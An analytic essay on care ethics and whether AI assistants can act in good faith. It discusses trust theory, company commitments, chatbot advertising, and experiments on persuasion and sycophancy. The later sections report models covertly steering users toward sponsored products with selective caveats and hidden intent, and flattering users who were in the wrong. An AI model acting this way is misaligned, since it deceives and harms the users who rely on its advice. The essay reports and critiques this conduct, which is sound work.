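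Mackenzie uses Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest* to show how this affects trust. Ruth, a widow in her mid-seventies, lives alone on the Australian coast. A stranger called Frida arrives and says the government has sent her to help for an hour a day. Before long Frida is filling the pantry, paying the bills and supplying the medication, and she has persuaded Ruth to sell her car. Each favour meets a real need, but Ruth no longer goes into town or sees her bank statements, so she loses her chances of finding out what Frida is doing. In the end Frida takes her to the bank to write a very large cheque.

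When Frida moves in and insists that Ruth invited her, Ruth is certain this is a lie. But she finds it so hard to believe Frida would lie to her that she begins to doubt her own mind. Mackenzie explains this with Karen Jones's idea that trust and distrust act as lenses. Someone who feels secure with her partner overlooks signs of an affair, while an insecure person sees them everywhere, and each finds evidence for what she already feels. Ruth swings between trust and distrust, and the more she distrusts her own judgement, the easier she is for Frida to manipulate.

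Her son Jeffrey, who lives in New Zealand, speaks to Frida on the phone and accepts her story on very little evidence. Mackenzie calls his trust morally corrupt because it relieves him of the duty to make sure his mother is safe. Maria's position is closer to Jeffrey's than to Ruth's. She chooses the help, her father lives with the results, and when she is tired she has a motive to believe the help is good.

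Pathogenic vulnerability distorts distrust as well. Mackenzie's other example is Aminata, the heroine of Lawrence Hill's *The Book of Negroes*, who is kidnapped from West Africa as a child and sold into slavery. She learns, with good reason, to distrust white people. As a free woman in Nova Scotia, she comes to feel close to the Witherspoons, a white couple who employ her and shelter her during a race riot, but they take her three-year-old daughter and sail for Boston. Yet other white people repay her trust, and she could not have managed without some of them. She was wise to distrust white people in general, but she could not use that rule to work out which offers of help to refuse.

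We can't tell from two novels how often help goes wrong in these ways, but Ruth's story suggests a practical check. Mackenzie thinks people who respond to someone's vulnerability should, as far as possible, restore that person's control over her own life. After six months with the assistant, Maria can ask whether she knows more about her father's medicines than before, and whether she still talks to the pharmacist.

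### Who decides what someone needs?

Critics of care ethics worry that it licenses paternalism, and care ethicists share the worry. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) warns that carers come to assume they know better than the people they look after. This assumption can have terrible results, as when Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their parents under what they called a protection policy. Mackenzie notes that the governments justified the policy as being in the children's best interests.

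Tronto replies that needs are open to argument, and that an institution which treats them as fixed will probably do harm. She would not leave the decision to either side alone, because professionals know things that patients do not but may have agendas of their own, and others may manipulate or distort the needs that disadvantaged people express. She therefore wants every caring institution to have a recognised place where people can argue about needs. This is a good answer to carers who never ask, but it helps less when the disagreement persists. If Maria's father scalds his hand and still wants to make his own tea, the carer must either leave the kettle within reach or take it away. Acting in good faith would mean starting from what he values, and he may value making his own tea more than avoiding another burn.

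Disability scholars also object that the language of care casts disabled people as passive recipients. The philosopher Anita Silvers argued in 1995 that helpers can choose how to help, while people who need help usually have to accept what is offered or go without. Many disability activists say that independence means deciding what help they get and how they get it, rather than managing without help. Tronto accepts much of this. Her seven warning signs of a bad institution include excluding care receivers from judgements about their own care, and she observes that people still talk to wheelchair users as if they were children. Staff may also treat a care receiver's suggestion as obstruction.

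Tronto also replies that everyone needs care all the time. A busy executive who pays someone to clean his house depends on care too, though he calls it a service. Kittay wants an ethic that both disabled people and their carers can embrace. Her demand that the person cared for accept the care as care gives that person a kind of veto, but a limited one, because she allows carers to refuse immoral or unjust demands. Neither reply gives that person control over the budget, which activists often want.

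The objection applies to Maria's use of the assistant, because she asks it about tablets that her father takes. He may never learn that she consulted it, and he has had no chance to mention that one of the tablets makes him feel sick.

### Families and institutions

Baier began with infants, and Noddings takes family life as a model for caring institutions. A company with millions of users has little in common with a mother, so readers may doubt that intimate care offers any guidance for dealing with such a company.

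Tronto largely agrees. Family care at its best seems automatic because relatives seldom have to discuss its purpose, know what they owe each other and are used to each other's habits. Institutions cannot take any of this for granted. She describes an aged mother with brittle bones who refuses to go into a home because none of those nearby would let her keep her dog. In another example, the manager of a home-care firm hears that an aide may have taken some money from a frail client's dresser. The aide might be a thief, or the client might have forgotten where she put the money, and the firm is short of aides. Love would not settle the matter, and Tronto wants institutions to have explicit procedures for resolving such conflicts. She also wants home-care workers to meet, in paid time, to compare notes on them.

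She does not think the market can replace the family as a model. Satisfaction surveys assume that customers are well informed and able to choose, and many people who need care are neither. Competition shows at most that one provider is better than another, and all of them may be bad. So Maria should not look to an AI company for a parent's love, or treat its popularity as a sign of good care. She can ask what the company says its purpose is, who has power over the assistant, and how the company handles disagreements with its users.

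### Robots and teams

Care ethicists faced these questions earlier with care robots. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) considers robots that designers make humanlike so that the people in their care will trust and comply with them. The paper regards this as deception that may violate a patient's autonomy. It examines AI ethics, robot ethics, bioethics and the ethics of care, and concludes that none of them deals adequately with the problem. It then outlines an "ethics of techno-care" that includes transparency, privacy, accountability and "minimally-necessary deception".

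Deception and transparency are hard to combine. Suppose a lonely man takes his tablets because the robot smiles as if pleased when he does. If he would stop once somebody explained that the smile is a mechanism, the arrangement fails Baier's expressibility test. But he might already know this and enjoy the smile anyway, as people enjoy puppets, in which case nobody is deceiving him.

Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025), in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, think that critics have asked too much of care robots. They distinguish rational trust, motivational trust and personal or intimate trust. Some care, especially for highly dependent people, requires intimate trust, and robots cannot take part in such a relationship. Robots can still be rationally trustworthy and, the paper argues, trustworthy in a thin motivational sense, although whether a machine can have motives at all is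 disputed. The paper proposes judging whether care robots are morally acceptable by considering trust in the whole team of humans and robots.

The team seems the right unit to judge. A machine might lift Maria's father out of bed without hurting anyone's back, while a carer who has known him for two years holds his hand and notices when he winces. The same machine would deserve less trust if the agency had bought it to use instead of sending a carer. An AI assistant can also be part of a team, if a pharmacist reviews its advice before Maria acts on it.

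### Care-washing and Civic AI

Software companies have started to use the language of care. In their July 2026 article *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Caroline Green, Donald Macaskill and Anna Steffeney call one danger "care-washing", in which a company's image and products suggest concern for users' well-being, dignity and autonomy while the company serves itself. Green works on AI ethics at Oxford, Macaskill heads the organisation Scottish Care, and Steffeney directs a technology group for the care economy. They point out that caring for people sometimes means discouraging them from using a system, whereas companies want them to keep using it. They also worry about the data a system in a care home can collect on the movements, speech and behaviour of frail people.

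Their other concerns are about care itself. If people accept that software can care, they may come to expect less human company for those who need looking after. Governments may also treat AI as a cure-all and give even fewer resources to carers, many of them women, who have long had too little support. Kittay's *doulia* requires society to support carers. If Maria's council offered her an assistant instead of a weekend off, it would be a poor substitute.

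The article's two main examples do not support the charge of care-washing equally well. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a constitution in January 2026 in which it says it wants Claude to attend to users' well-being, autonomy and dignity. That is a claim about a product, and the charge would fit if the company did not live up to it. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* recommends helping displaced workers into care jobs, which is a proposal about employment. Green and colleagues present no evidence that companies that use caring language treat their users worse than others do, but they do give users a reason not to be reassured by the words alone. A published promise still has some value, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does.

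In a shorter piece, *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green objects that technology companies are already defining care while the people who give and receive it are not. Her alternative is Civic AI, which she developed with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. It turns Tronto's phases of care into principles for governing AI. Attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness come from the four original phases, and solidarity comes from "caring with". A sixth principle, symbiosis, requires that people be able to hand over or shut down every system.

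Tang (2026) pictures many small assistants in place of one powerful system. A school, a clinic and a union would each have its own, which its members could inspect, contest and replace. Tang calls such an assistant a Kami, after the spirits in Japanese tradition that each belong to a particular river or grove. People whom it harms should be able to force a repair, not just fill in a complaints form that nobody reads.

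Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where in 2024 scammers flooded the internet with fake videos of well-known people. The organisers texted 200,000 people at random and chose 447 by lottery to deliberate online in 44 groups, with AI transcribing and summarising the discussions. Eighty-five per cent endorsed the core recommendations, and Tang reports that impersonation scam advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. But Taiwan also changed its law to make advertisers prove their identity, which may account for much of the fall. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can help write rules for technology companies, but it is not a test of an assistant that advises one person about tablets.

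Tang readily concedes that many small, locally controlled systems are less efficient than one large one. They could also encourage parochialism, or favouring the people who are closest, which Tronto names alongside paternalism as a danger of care. Solidarity, with its open standards and freedom to leave, is meant to guard against this, but a neighbourhood with few volunteers may still end up with a worse assistant. Tronto has also asked whether Civic AI can resist the demands of "wealth-care". In reply, Tang draws on a debate among AI agents representing people's views and calls for publicly run computing, open-source systems and data that people can take with them. Tang describes what resistance would require but does not show that anyone will pay for it.

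Supporters disagree about how far to extend the idea of care to the machine. Slaughter (2026), in *Self-Actualisation & Care*, welcomes a system that "must be relational but is not necessarily human" and hopes people can enable machines to relate to others this way. Green and colleagues insist that AI remain a tool. In a talk published by archive.tw (2026), Tang borrows an idea from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that the only known case of a weaker being taming a stronger one is a baby turning a woman into a mother. Civic AI doesn't need this analogy, though it is appealing, because Tang's design relies on people being able to inspect, replace and switch off their assistants, which a baby cannot do to its mother.

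### Which phases can Maria observe?

Maria has no clinic with a Kami. She has an ordinary assistant on her phone, and she can try Tronto's phases on it.

"Caring about" is partly visible to her. The assistant cannot see that her father has lost weight, and it usually knows only what she types. She can notice whether it asks about his kidneys and other medicines before it answers, but not whether it has left out a question that a pharmacist would have asked.

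Caring for means accepting responsibility, and Maria can look up who accepts it. The app may name the company behind the model, offer a way to report a dangerous answer, and state in its terms what the provider will and will not answer for. Tronto complains that institutions talk about care givers and care receivers but have no name for the people responsible, who therefore escape notice. They can do so easily when two companies are behind an app. Maria can read what each company promises, but she would probably learn whether it keeps its promises only after something had gone wrong.

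Caregiving is the phase of care that the user can judge least, because the advice is a credence good, meaning that she can't readily assess its quality even after using it. She sees only that the answer is quick, polite and well organised.

She can see more of care-receiving. If she writes that her father felt dizzy after the second tablet, she can see whether the advice changes and whether the assistant tells her to ring a doctor. A change is not always a good sign, since assistants can be too ready to agree with their users. To check for this, she could complain without adding any new fact and see whether the assistant gives way. She cannot see whether her report reaches anyone who could correct the same mistake for other people. Her father is best placed to say how the care went, so she would have to ask him.

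A single user can see little of what "caring with" requires. Maria can find out whether she can take her records to another service, and can try to move them. But she cannot tell from her own conversations whether the assistant serves a carer who writes in broken English as well as it serves her, or whether the company consulted any carers before launching it. Somebody would have to compare many users' experiences and publish the results.

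## Can an assistant act in good faith if it may have no motives?

Baier, Jones and Hawley wrote about trust in people. A carer can wish Maria's father well, feel moved because he needs her, or give her word and keep it, but the assistant on Maria's phone may be unable to do any of these things. Several philosophers conclude that trusting an assistant makes no more sense than trusting a lift.

### The category-error argument

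In 2019 the European Commission presented ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", written by a group of 52 experts. Under the guidelines, both the technology and the organisations behind it should be trustworthy. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticised them in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that robust AI would just make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving badly.

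Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind such objections before rejecting it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has good will towards the truster, or keeps moral obligations to them.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

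If this is right, calling an assistant untrustworthy is as mistaken as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues compare this to saying that a number has a colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions for it do not exist. Maria's trust in her assistant would always be unwarranted in this way, even if all its answers were correct.

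*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) defends the argument at length. Ryan says that someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. She may also feel betrayed if it fails, and she expects it to act from good will or from a sense of what it owes her. Ryan accepts that people can meet the first three conditions with AI, but he denies that AI can betray them or act from such motives. He borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines rushing his wife to hospital in a self-driving car and telling its humanlike robot chauffeur to drive through a red light. The robot refuses because its task is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no other choice.

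Ryan argues that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing, so it cannot have good will. He also thinks it cannot have obligations, because it cannot take the blame for what it does. On his view, users can only predict its behavior from its past performance. Some theorists call this trust too, but Ryan considers it mere reliance. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict that he will treat them well, but if they know why, they do not trust him.

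Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reach the same conclusion about products such as Alexa and Siri. They hold that someone we trust takes on an obligation to act in our interests, which a machine carrying out instructions cannot do. They even find it absurd to say that a person is vulnerable to a machine, because that would imply the machine might betray her. Ryan's view is more plausible here, because bad advice about tablets could put Maria's father in hospital whether or not anyone had betrayed him.

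Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also ask why people still talk about trust. They describe an American couple suing Google because its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where robbers attacked their rental car. The app had offered only to find a route, whereas an assistant does so many things that its users can hardly say what they rely on it for. It also talks to them, so they apply social rules to it, and it usually answers without saying how sure it is. Newer assistants can express doubt, but Maria's assistant covers even more subjects than Siri did and holds longer conversations.

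### Must whatever we trust have motives?

Most replies attack the first step of the argument, the premise that trust involves a human quality. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, describes the history behind this premise. Philosophers developed their accounts of trust by thinking about friends, spouses and doctors, so machines unsurprisingly do not fit them. This is a reason to re-examine the premise, but it does not show that the premise is false.

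Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can trust objects as well as agents. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. In a field full of gopher holes, she has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, because she tests each step. Nguyen thinks people need this unquestioning attitude because nobody has time to question everything. They also come to treat the things they trust almost as parts of themselves. When a rope fails, the climber can feel betrayed by it, much as she might by her own memory or shaking hands.

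Nguyen presents this as another kind of trust besides the one Baier described, and it fits Maria well. After three months she no longer wonders whether to believe what the assistant writes about tablets, and she would be shaken to find it had been wrong. But Nguyen describes her attitude without establishing whether she was wise to adopt it. It is riskier to stop questioning an assistant than a rope, because a rope has a single use and usually wears out slowly, while a company can change an assistant overnight.

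Another reply is that the motives can belong to someone else. Manzini and colleagues describe the view that people trust a machine in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it, so the machine needs no good will of its own. Ryan could accept most of this, because he thinks people can trust companies. He says eBay buyers rely on the website's algorithms but trust the firm to protect them from fraud.

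Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in a thing cannot always be reduced to trust in its makers. Developers do not fully understand or control what machine learning produces, and a climber's old rope may have frayed even if its manufacturer had good intentions. Maria could be right about the company's good will and still get advice that nobody there intended.

Manzini and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind when they wrote, also argue from uncertainty. Philosophers who contrast reliability with trust call something reliable when it behaves with law-like regularity. AI systems often don't, because they are complex and opaque, learn from experience, and sometimes depart from what their developers intended. Manzini and colleagues grant that it may be a category error to trust AI because of supposed inner states. But they think the concept of trust can still apply, because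 people are uncertain about what these systems will do, and every trust relationship involves uncertainty.

Uncertainty about what an assistant will do does not show that trusting it is appropriate. A farmer is uncertain about the weather but does not trust the clouds, and people call an engineer when a lift stops at random floors. Uncertainty explains why a user would want to rely on something besides the assistant's past performance, but it does not give her anything else to rely on.

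According to Ryan, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh concedes that artefacts do not meet the usual criteria for trust, but says that people can have "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" in a machine that appears to them as a social being. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what the machine can do. Manzini and colleagues point out that many people who know they are not dealing with a moral agent still feel that they are in a relationship of trust, which makes them vulnerable to anyone who misuses the technology. Humanlike behaviour may even make up for poor reliability in their eyes. Maria's feeling that she trusts the assistant is a reason to protect her from misuse, but it is not evidence that the assistant deserves her trust.

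Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate notion of trust for AI. A trustworthy system, like a trustworthy person, must be reliable, but reliability is not enough because people who take a risk want further assurance. That assurance comes from motives or moral obligations between people, and from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy in AI. For example, programs that detect skin cancer have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin, which a patient could not tell from the overall accuracy alone.

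Ryan could answer that people owe one another fairness, so the patient should hold the hospital responsible for it, not the software. That seems right, but it barely changes what anyone should check. Whether or not the program should be called "trustworthy", a patient needs to know how often it works and whether it works for skin like hers.

### Do assistants lack motives?

Fewer writers challenge the claim that AI systems have no motives. Zanotti and colleagues mention one group who say that trustworthiness requires some kind of intention, but who define intention loosely enough for a machine to have one. Llorca Albareda and colleagues similarly call care robots trustworthy in a thin motivational sense. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) places self-driving cars and robot surgeons somewhere between people and objects. Donati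 thinks it would be a mistake to treat them as moral agents, but unlike a bookshelf, they assess a situation and make decisions on which lives depend. This shows that their failures can be very serious, but not that they care about anyone.

Zanotti and colleagues assume that current systems have no motives, and they regard machines with consciousness and free will as conjecture. Ryan's case for the claim is dated. He limits it to "narrow" AI, designed for specific tasks, and he describes any emotional reaction from such a system as a programmed response. An assistant that can discuss tablets, care agencies and tax forms is not narrow in this sense, and nobody wrote its replies in advance. It may still feel nothing, but critics can no longer support that conclusion by saying that the system only repeats what its programmers put in.

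Even if an assistant has no motives, it can serve somebody else's. The holiday assistant that Manzini and colleagues imagine can favour the firms that have paid without wanting anything. Its designers have built in an aim that conflicts with the user's interests and hidden it from her. The comparison with numbers and colours fails here because nobody can make the number seven red, but a company can make an assistant favour its paying partners. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the company has done so.

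### Trust without trustworthiness

The conclusion that people cannot trust AI might mean that they are unable to, or only that they would always be wrong to. Massaguer Gómez (2025), in *Should we Trust Social Robots?*, distinguishes these claims. People can develop something like interpersonal trust in a social robot because they perceive and treat it as trustworthy, even though it lacks the properties that would make it either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Massaguer Gómez therefore accepts the category-error argument as a description of robots, but not of the people who use them. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because robots can do harm and it may be unclear who has to put it right.

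Sweeney (2023) argues in *Trusting Social Robots* that a social robot's façade makes it easier to trust but also threatens to undermine that trust. A person who responds to a robot's friendly manner may trust it less after thinking about where that manner comes from. Sweeney concludes that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a human, must rest on an independent judgement that the product is reliable.

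Maria would be wise to follow this advice and ignore the assistant's warmth when she decides whether to believe it. But she needs to know more than whether it is reliable. An app could give accurate opening hours, prices and inspection results for every agency it listed and still rank one first because it had paid.

### Felt concern, trained disposition and promised conduct

Someone who says that an assistant acts in good faith could mean that it feels concern for the user, that training has given it a stable disposition to serve the user even when nobody is checking, or only that it behaves as its provider has promised.

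People can easily assume that an assistant feels concern. Masotti explains in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that people who display certain emotions are usually trustworthy, so we have learned to judge others by these displays. An assistant that has learned from human writing can produce the same signs without the same connection to trustworthiness. If it tells Maria that she must be exhausted and that her father is lucky to have her, she learns very little about whether it will warn her about his tablets.

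Someone seeking advice can do without felt concern. Nguyen mentions Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will. Concern matters in a carer largely because of what it leads her to do. A carer who is concerned about an old man will check his tablets when nobody is watching and respond sensibly to situations that her instructions do not cover. An assistant that reliably did the same without feeling anything would keep him just as safe, but it would not be enough if he wanted to spend the evening with someone who was glad to see him.

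A trained disposition is a tendency to give answers that serve the user across the whole range of cases users bring. The sexist employer has no such disposition towards his staff, since he would treat them differently if the law changed. An assistant with the right disposition would ask Maria about kidney disease regardless of how anxious she sounded or whether her question resembled a test.

Donati describes a theory of trustworthiness by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp that fits this sense of good faith. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet the obligations that come with a thing's function. Trustworthiness in this sense requires no human psychology and comes in degrees, depending on how many obligations a system meets and how strongly it is disposed to meet them. Some obligations come from what the designer intended, and others from the performance that keeps the thing useful.

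Designers can intend the wrong thing. The holiday assistant does exactly what its makers want when it recommends a hotel that has paid. Its users might abandon it if they knew, but they do not, so they keep using it. An assistant disposed to do what its designers intended therefore acts in good faith only if they intended it to serve its users in ways those users would recognise as serving them.

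Promised conduct is what the provider has publicly said the assistant will and won't do. It fits Hawley's account of trust, because a company can make a commitment even if its product cannot. Maria also knows from the promise what she is entitled to complain about. But a company can sincerely promise that its assistant will put users first and then fail to train one that does.

Maria needs the assistant to have the disposition, because her father's safety depends on it. Without it, even excellent promises from the company might get her compensation only after he fell ill. If the assistant had the disposition but the company had promised nothing, she would get good advice today. But the company could retrain the assistant next month to favour its partners, and she could not accuse the company of breaking its word. So she needs the promise as well, particularly as she cannot see the disposition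 for herself.

### Betrayal, apology and responsibility

If assistants feel no concern, Maria loses some things she could expect from a human helper. Donati quotes Hawley's example of a precious glass vase. If a friend carelessly breaks the vase, the owner may demand an apology, but it would be inappropriate to demand one from a shelf that collapsed under the vase.

If the assistant recommends a poor agency because its provider took money from the agency after promising not to, the provider has betrayed Maria. If the fault came from training and nobody knew about it, it is less clear that anyone has betrayed her. Ryan would say that the people behind the system breached her trust by failing to set up adequate procedures, which is convincing where better procedures existed. But even careful developers of opaque systems will sometimes cause harm they could not have foreseen, and Maria may then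 have no one to accuse. If a carer let her down, she could confront the carer and judge from the response whether to keep employing them, but she cannot learn the same thing by confronting the assistant.

The assistant will apologise readily if she complains. When a carer apologises, she admits a fault and gives some reason to expect better, since she would be ashamed to do the same thing again. The assistant may give a better answer later in the conversation, but its apology does not by itself change the underlying model, so another carer could receive the same bad advice that evening. To do any good, an apology would have to come from the company, together with a correction.

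Even if an assistant has no motives, people can still be responsible for what it does. Ryan discusses Andreas Matthias's argument that blaming manufacturers for what learning machines do would be unjust, because nobody has enough control over the machines. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car was driving itself. If responsibility makes companies slower to release products, he thinks they should be slower. He and Freiman worry that talk of "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility onto systems that cannot bear it.

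Ryan shows that companies ought to answer for their systems, but that does not mean they will. Whether a company does depends partly on whether it has promised anything definite. If it has said only that its assistant is helpful and caring, Maria will find it hard to prove that the company broke its word.

### What companies say they intend

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe the character or behaviour each company intends its models to have. The Model Spec ranks a deployer's instructions above the user's, so even a model that followed it perfectly would not serve only the user.

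Anthropic's statement that it wants Claude to attend to users' well-being expresses an aim, which a company can miss without breaking its word. OpenAI, by contrast, has committed never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions. If it broke that commitment, users could say the company had betrayed them.

Neither kind of statement is evidence that the model has the intended disposition. Trainers can reward a model for its outputs, but they cannot directly reward it for having the right reasons. Suppose they want it to respect people's autonomy, so they prefer answers that lay out the options and leave the choice to the user. The model might learn to help people make their own decisions, or it might learn to add a respectful sentence whenever a question resembles its training questions. Both models would score well, and the difference might appear only later,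 for example when Maria's father writes to the assistant himself, in short misspelt messages, and it tells him what to do without asking what he wants. OpenAI accepts that a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons.

Company statements are no better evidence that a model feels concern. A provider could write that its model cares about users, that it feels nothing, or that nobody knows, and could train the model to say the same, whether or not the model had any feelings.

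Maria would probably learn little by asking the assistant whether it has her interests at heart, because its answer would come from the same training as the rest of its behaviour. An assistant with the right disposition would probably say yes, and so would one that had learned only how such an assistant talks. The model's behaviour in situations unlike those in its training would be better evidence, and outside testers can create many more of these situations than she can.

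## Whose interests does the assistant serve when they conflict with the user's?

When Maria asks an assistant which home-care agency to hire, the company behind it may have interests besides giving her a good answer. An agency may have paid the company for a place on the list. The company may also want her to keep chatting, because people who use an assistant more are more likely to subscribe or see advertisements. It may want her to press the thumbs-up button, because its engineers train new models partly on such ratings. If she asked through a care-comparison app, the firm that runs the app may have given the assistant standing instructions about which agencies to favour.

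A paid recommendation need not conflict with the user's interests, since the agency that pays may be the best in town. But an agency has little reason to pay for a recommendation it would get anyway, so it is most likely to pay when the assistant would otherwise have recommended a competitor.

An ordinary advertisement would appear near the answer in a box marked "Sponsored". Paid placement inside the answer looks like advice, with a warm paragraph about one agency and a single line about each of its rivals. An assistant trained on approval may tell the user that any plan is sensible. An assistant with engagement targets might end every reply by offering one more thing, or in some apps plead with the user not to leave. A list shaped by the app company's instructions looks like any other list.

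### What providers say about advertising

The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to object to advertising in ChatGPT on aesthetic grounds alone, and could easily imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy or where to go on holiday. The company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October it was extending them to a total of 89 countries, and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

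OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements do not influence answers and are always labelled and kept separate from them. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement, but they do not see the chats. Only the free plan and the cheap Go plan carry advertisements, and people on the free plan can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. During the test, no advertisements may appear near sensitive topics such as health. Maria's question about the tablets should therefore bring none, though it is less clear how the company would classify her question about agencies. Altman put the central promise more bluntly in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

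The conversation does influence the advertisements, however. OpenAI chooses them based on the current topic, the user's past chats and the advertisements she has responded to before. In March it reported that the test had not changed its measures of consumer trust. This offers little reassurance, because the experiments described below give reason to doubt that users can tell when advertising is affecting them.

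Google has shown advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, since May 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* quotes the company as saying they can appear "directly within or alongside" the generated responses, in sections labelled "Sponsored". In the United States, they now also appear in replies to follow-up questions. Google also plans sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google's Search growth slips to 12%*. Labelling advertisements protects users less than promising that nobody has paid to change the answer.

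In March 2026, Google said that people who connected their own apps to AI Mode saw no advertisements, but that advertising would probably come. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that Google has since begun testing advertisements on those users. Google says that it does not base advertisements directly on anyone's Gmail inbox, but it may use summaries and inferences drawn from connected apps. It excludes sensitive categories such as health. Someone who connected her email that spring because the service had no advertising relied on a policy that lasted a few months.

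Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. By contrast, *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide by the software vendor Stands, lists Anthropic's Claude as free of advertising. A provider whose assistant carries no advertisements may still want its users to stay subscribed.

OpenAI's promise covers ChatGPT's own answers. Reuters reports that in September the company began testing agents sponsored by businesses. OpenAI had earlier said that users would soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. If Maria talks to a care agency's agent, it will be there to sell her the agency's services, but it will appear in the same window as the assistant she was just using and may have much the same tone.

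### When the answer itself is the advertisement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) shows how much difference this could make. In its experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, without telling the participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the promoted books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one group, the model put the promoted books first and described them neutrally. For another, it was instructed to persuade people to choose those books.

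With the search page, 22.4 per cent of people chose a promoted book, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. When a chat listed promoted books first, 26.8 per cent chose one, though this difference could also be due to chance. When the model used persuasion, the figure was 61.2 per cent. The results were similar for all five models.

The models praised the promoted books almost every time, but the customers they persuaded had more often seen the other books described with caveats, or flatly and briefly. The models chose their own tactics, so these are correlations and may partly reflect which customers were easier to persuade. The models rarely invented anything outright. If an assistant answered Maria's question this way, it would list several agencies and mention a small drawback for every one except the one it was promoting. Each drawback might be real, and someone checking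 the answer sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct.

Only 22.3 per cent of the people the model tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7 per cent), but fewer also reported bias (14.6 per cent).

It is harder to say how much harm this did. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. It may also mean that the steering did readers little harm, since the catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books and the promoted ones were a random sample of it. Care agencies differ in quality much more than those books do. But people may be more careful when choosing a carer than a novel, and the experiment covered only one shopping session with one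 cheap product.

A business that builds its app on somebody else's model can give the same kind of instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after the operator gently nudged them. The paper then tests short requests that an ordinary user could add to counter this. It covers twelve models, with a hundred trials of each model in each experiment. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

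As its title suggests, *Just Ask for a Table* advises users to request a table, which has the same columns for every option and so probably leaves less room for describing rivals in half a sentence. Maria could ask for one with hourly rates, inspection results and the length of a visit. But she would have to know she needed it, and any agency the app had left out would still be missing. The paper itself concludes that in some circumstances neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites can help, so the outcome depends entirely on how the developer trained the model.

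### Training on what users like

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It can develop without any outside party paying for it. If people give higher ratings to answers that take their side, and developers train models to earn high ratings, the models will learn to take people's side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is in eleven models. In response to requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the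 poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The forum's verdict is one community's opinion, but the result was similar when paid online workers were the judges instead.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel.

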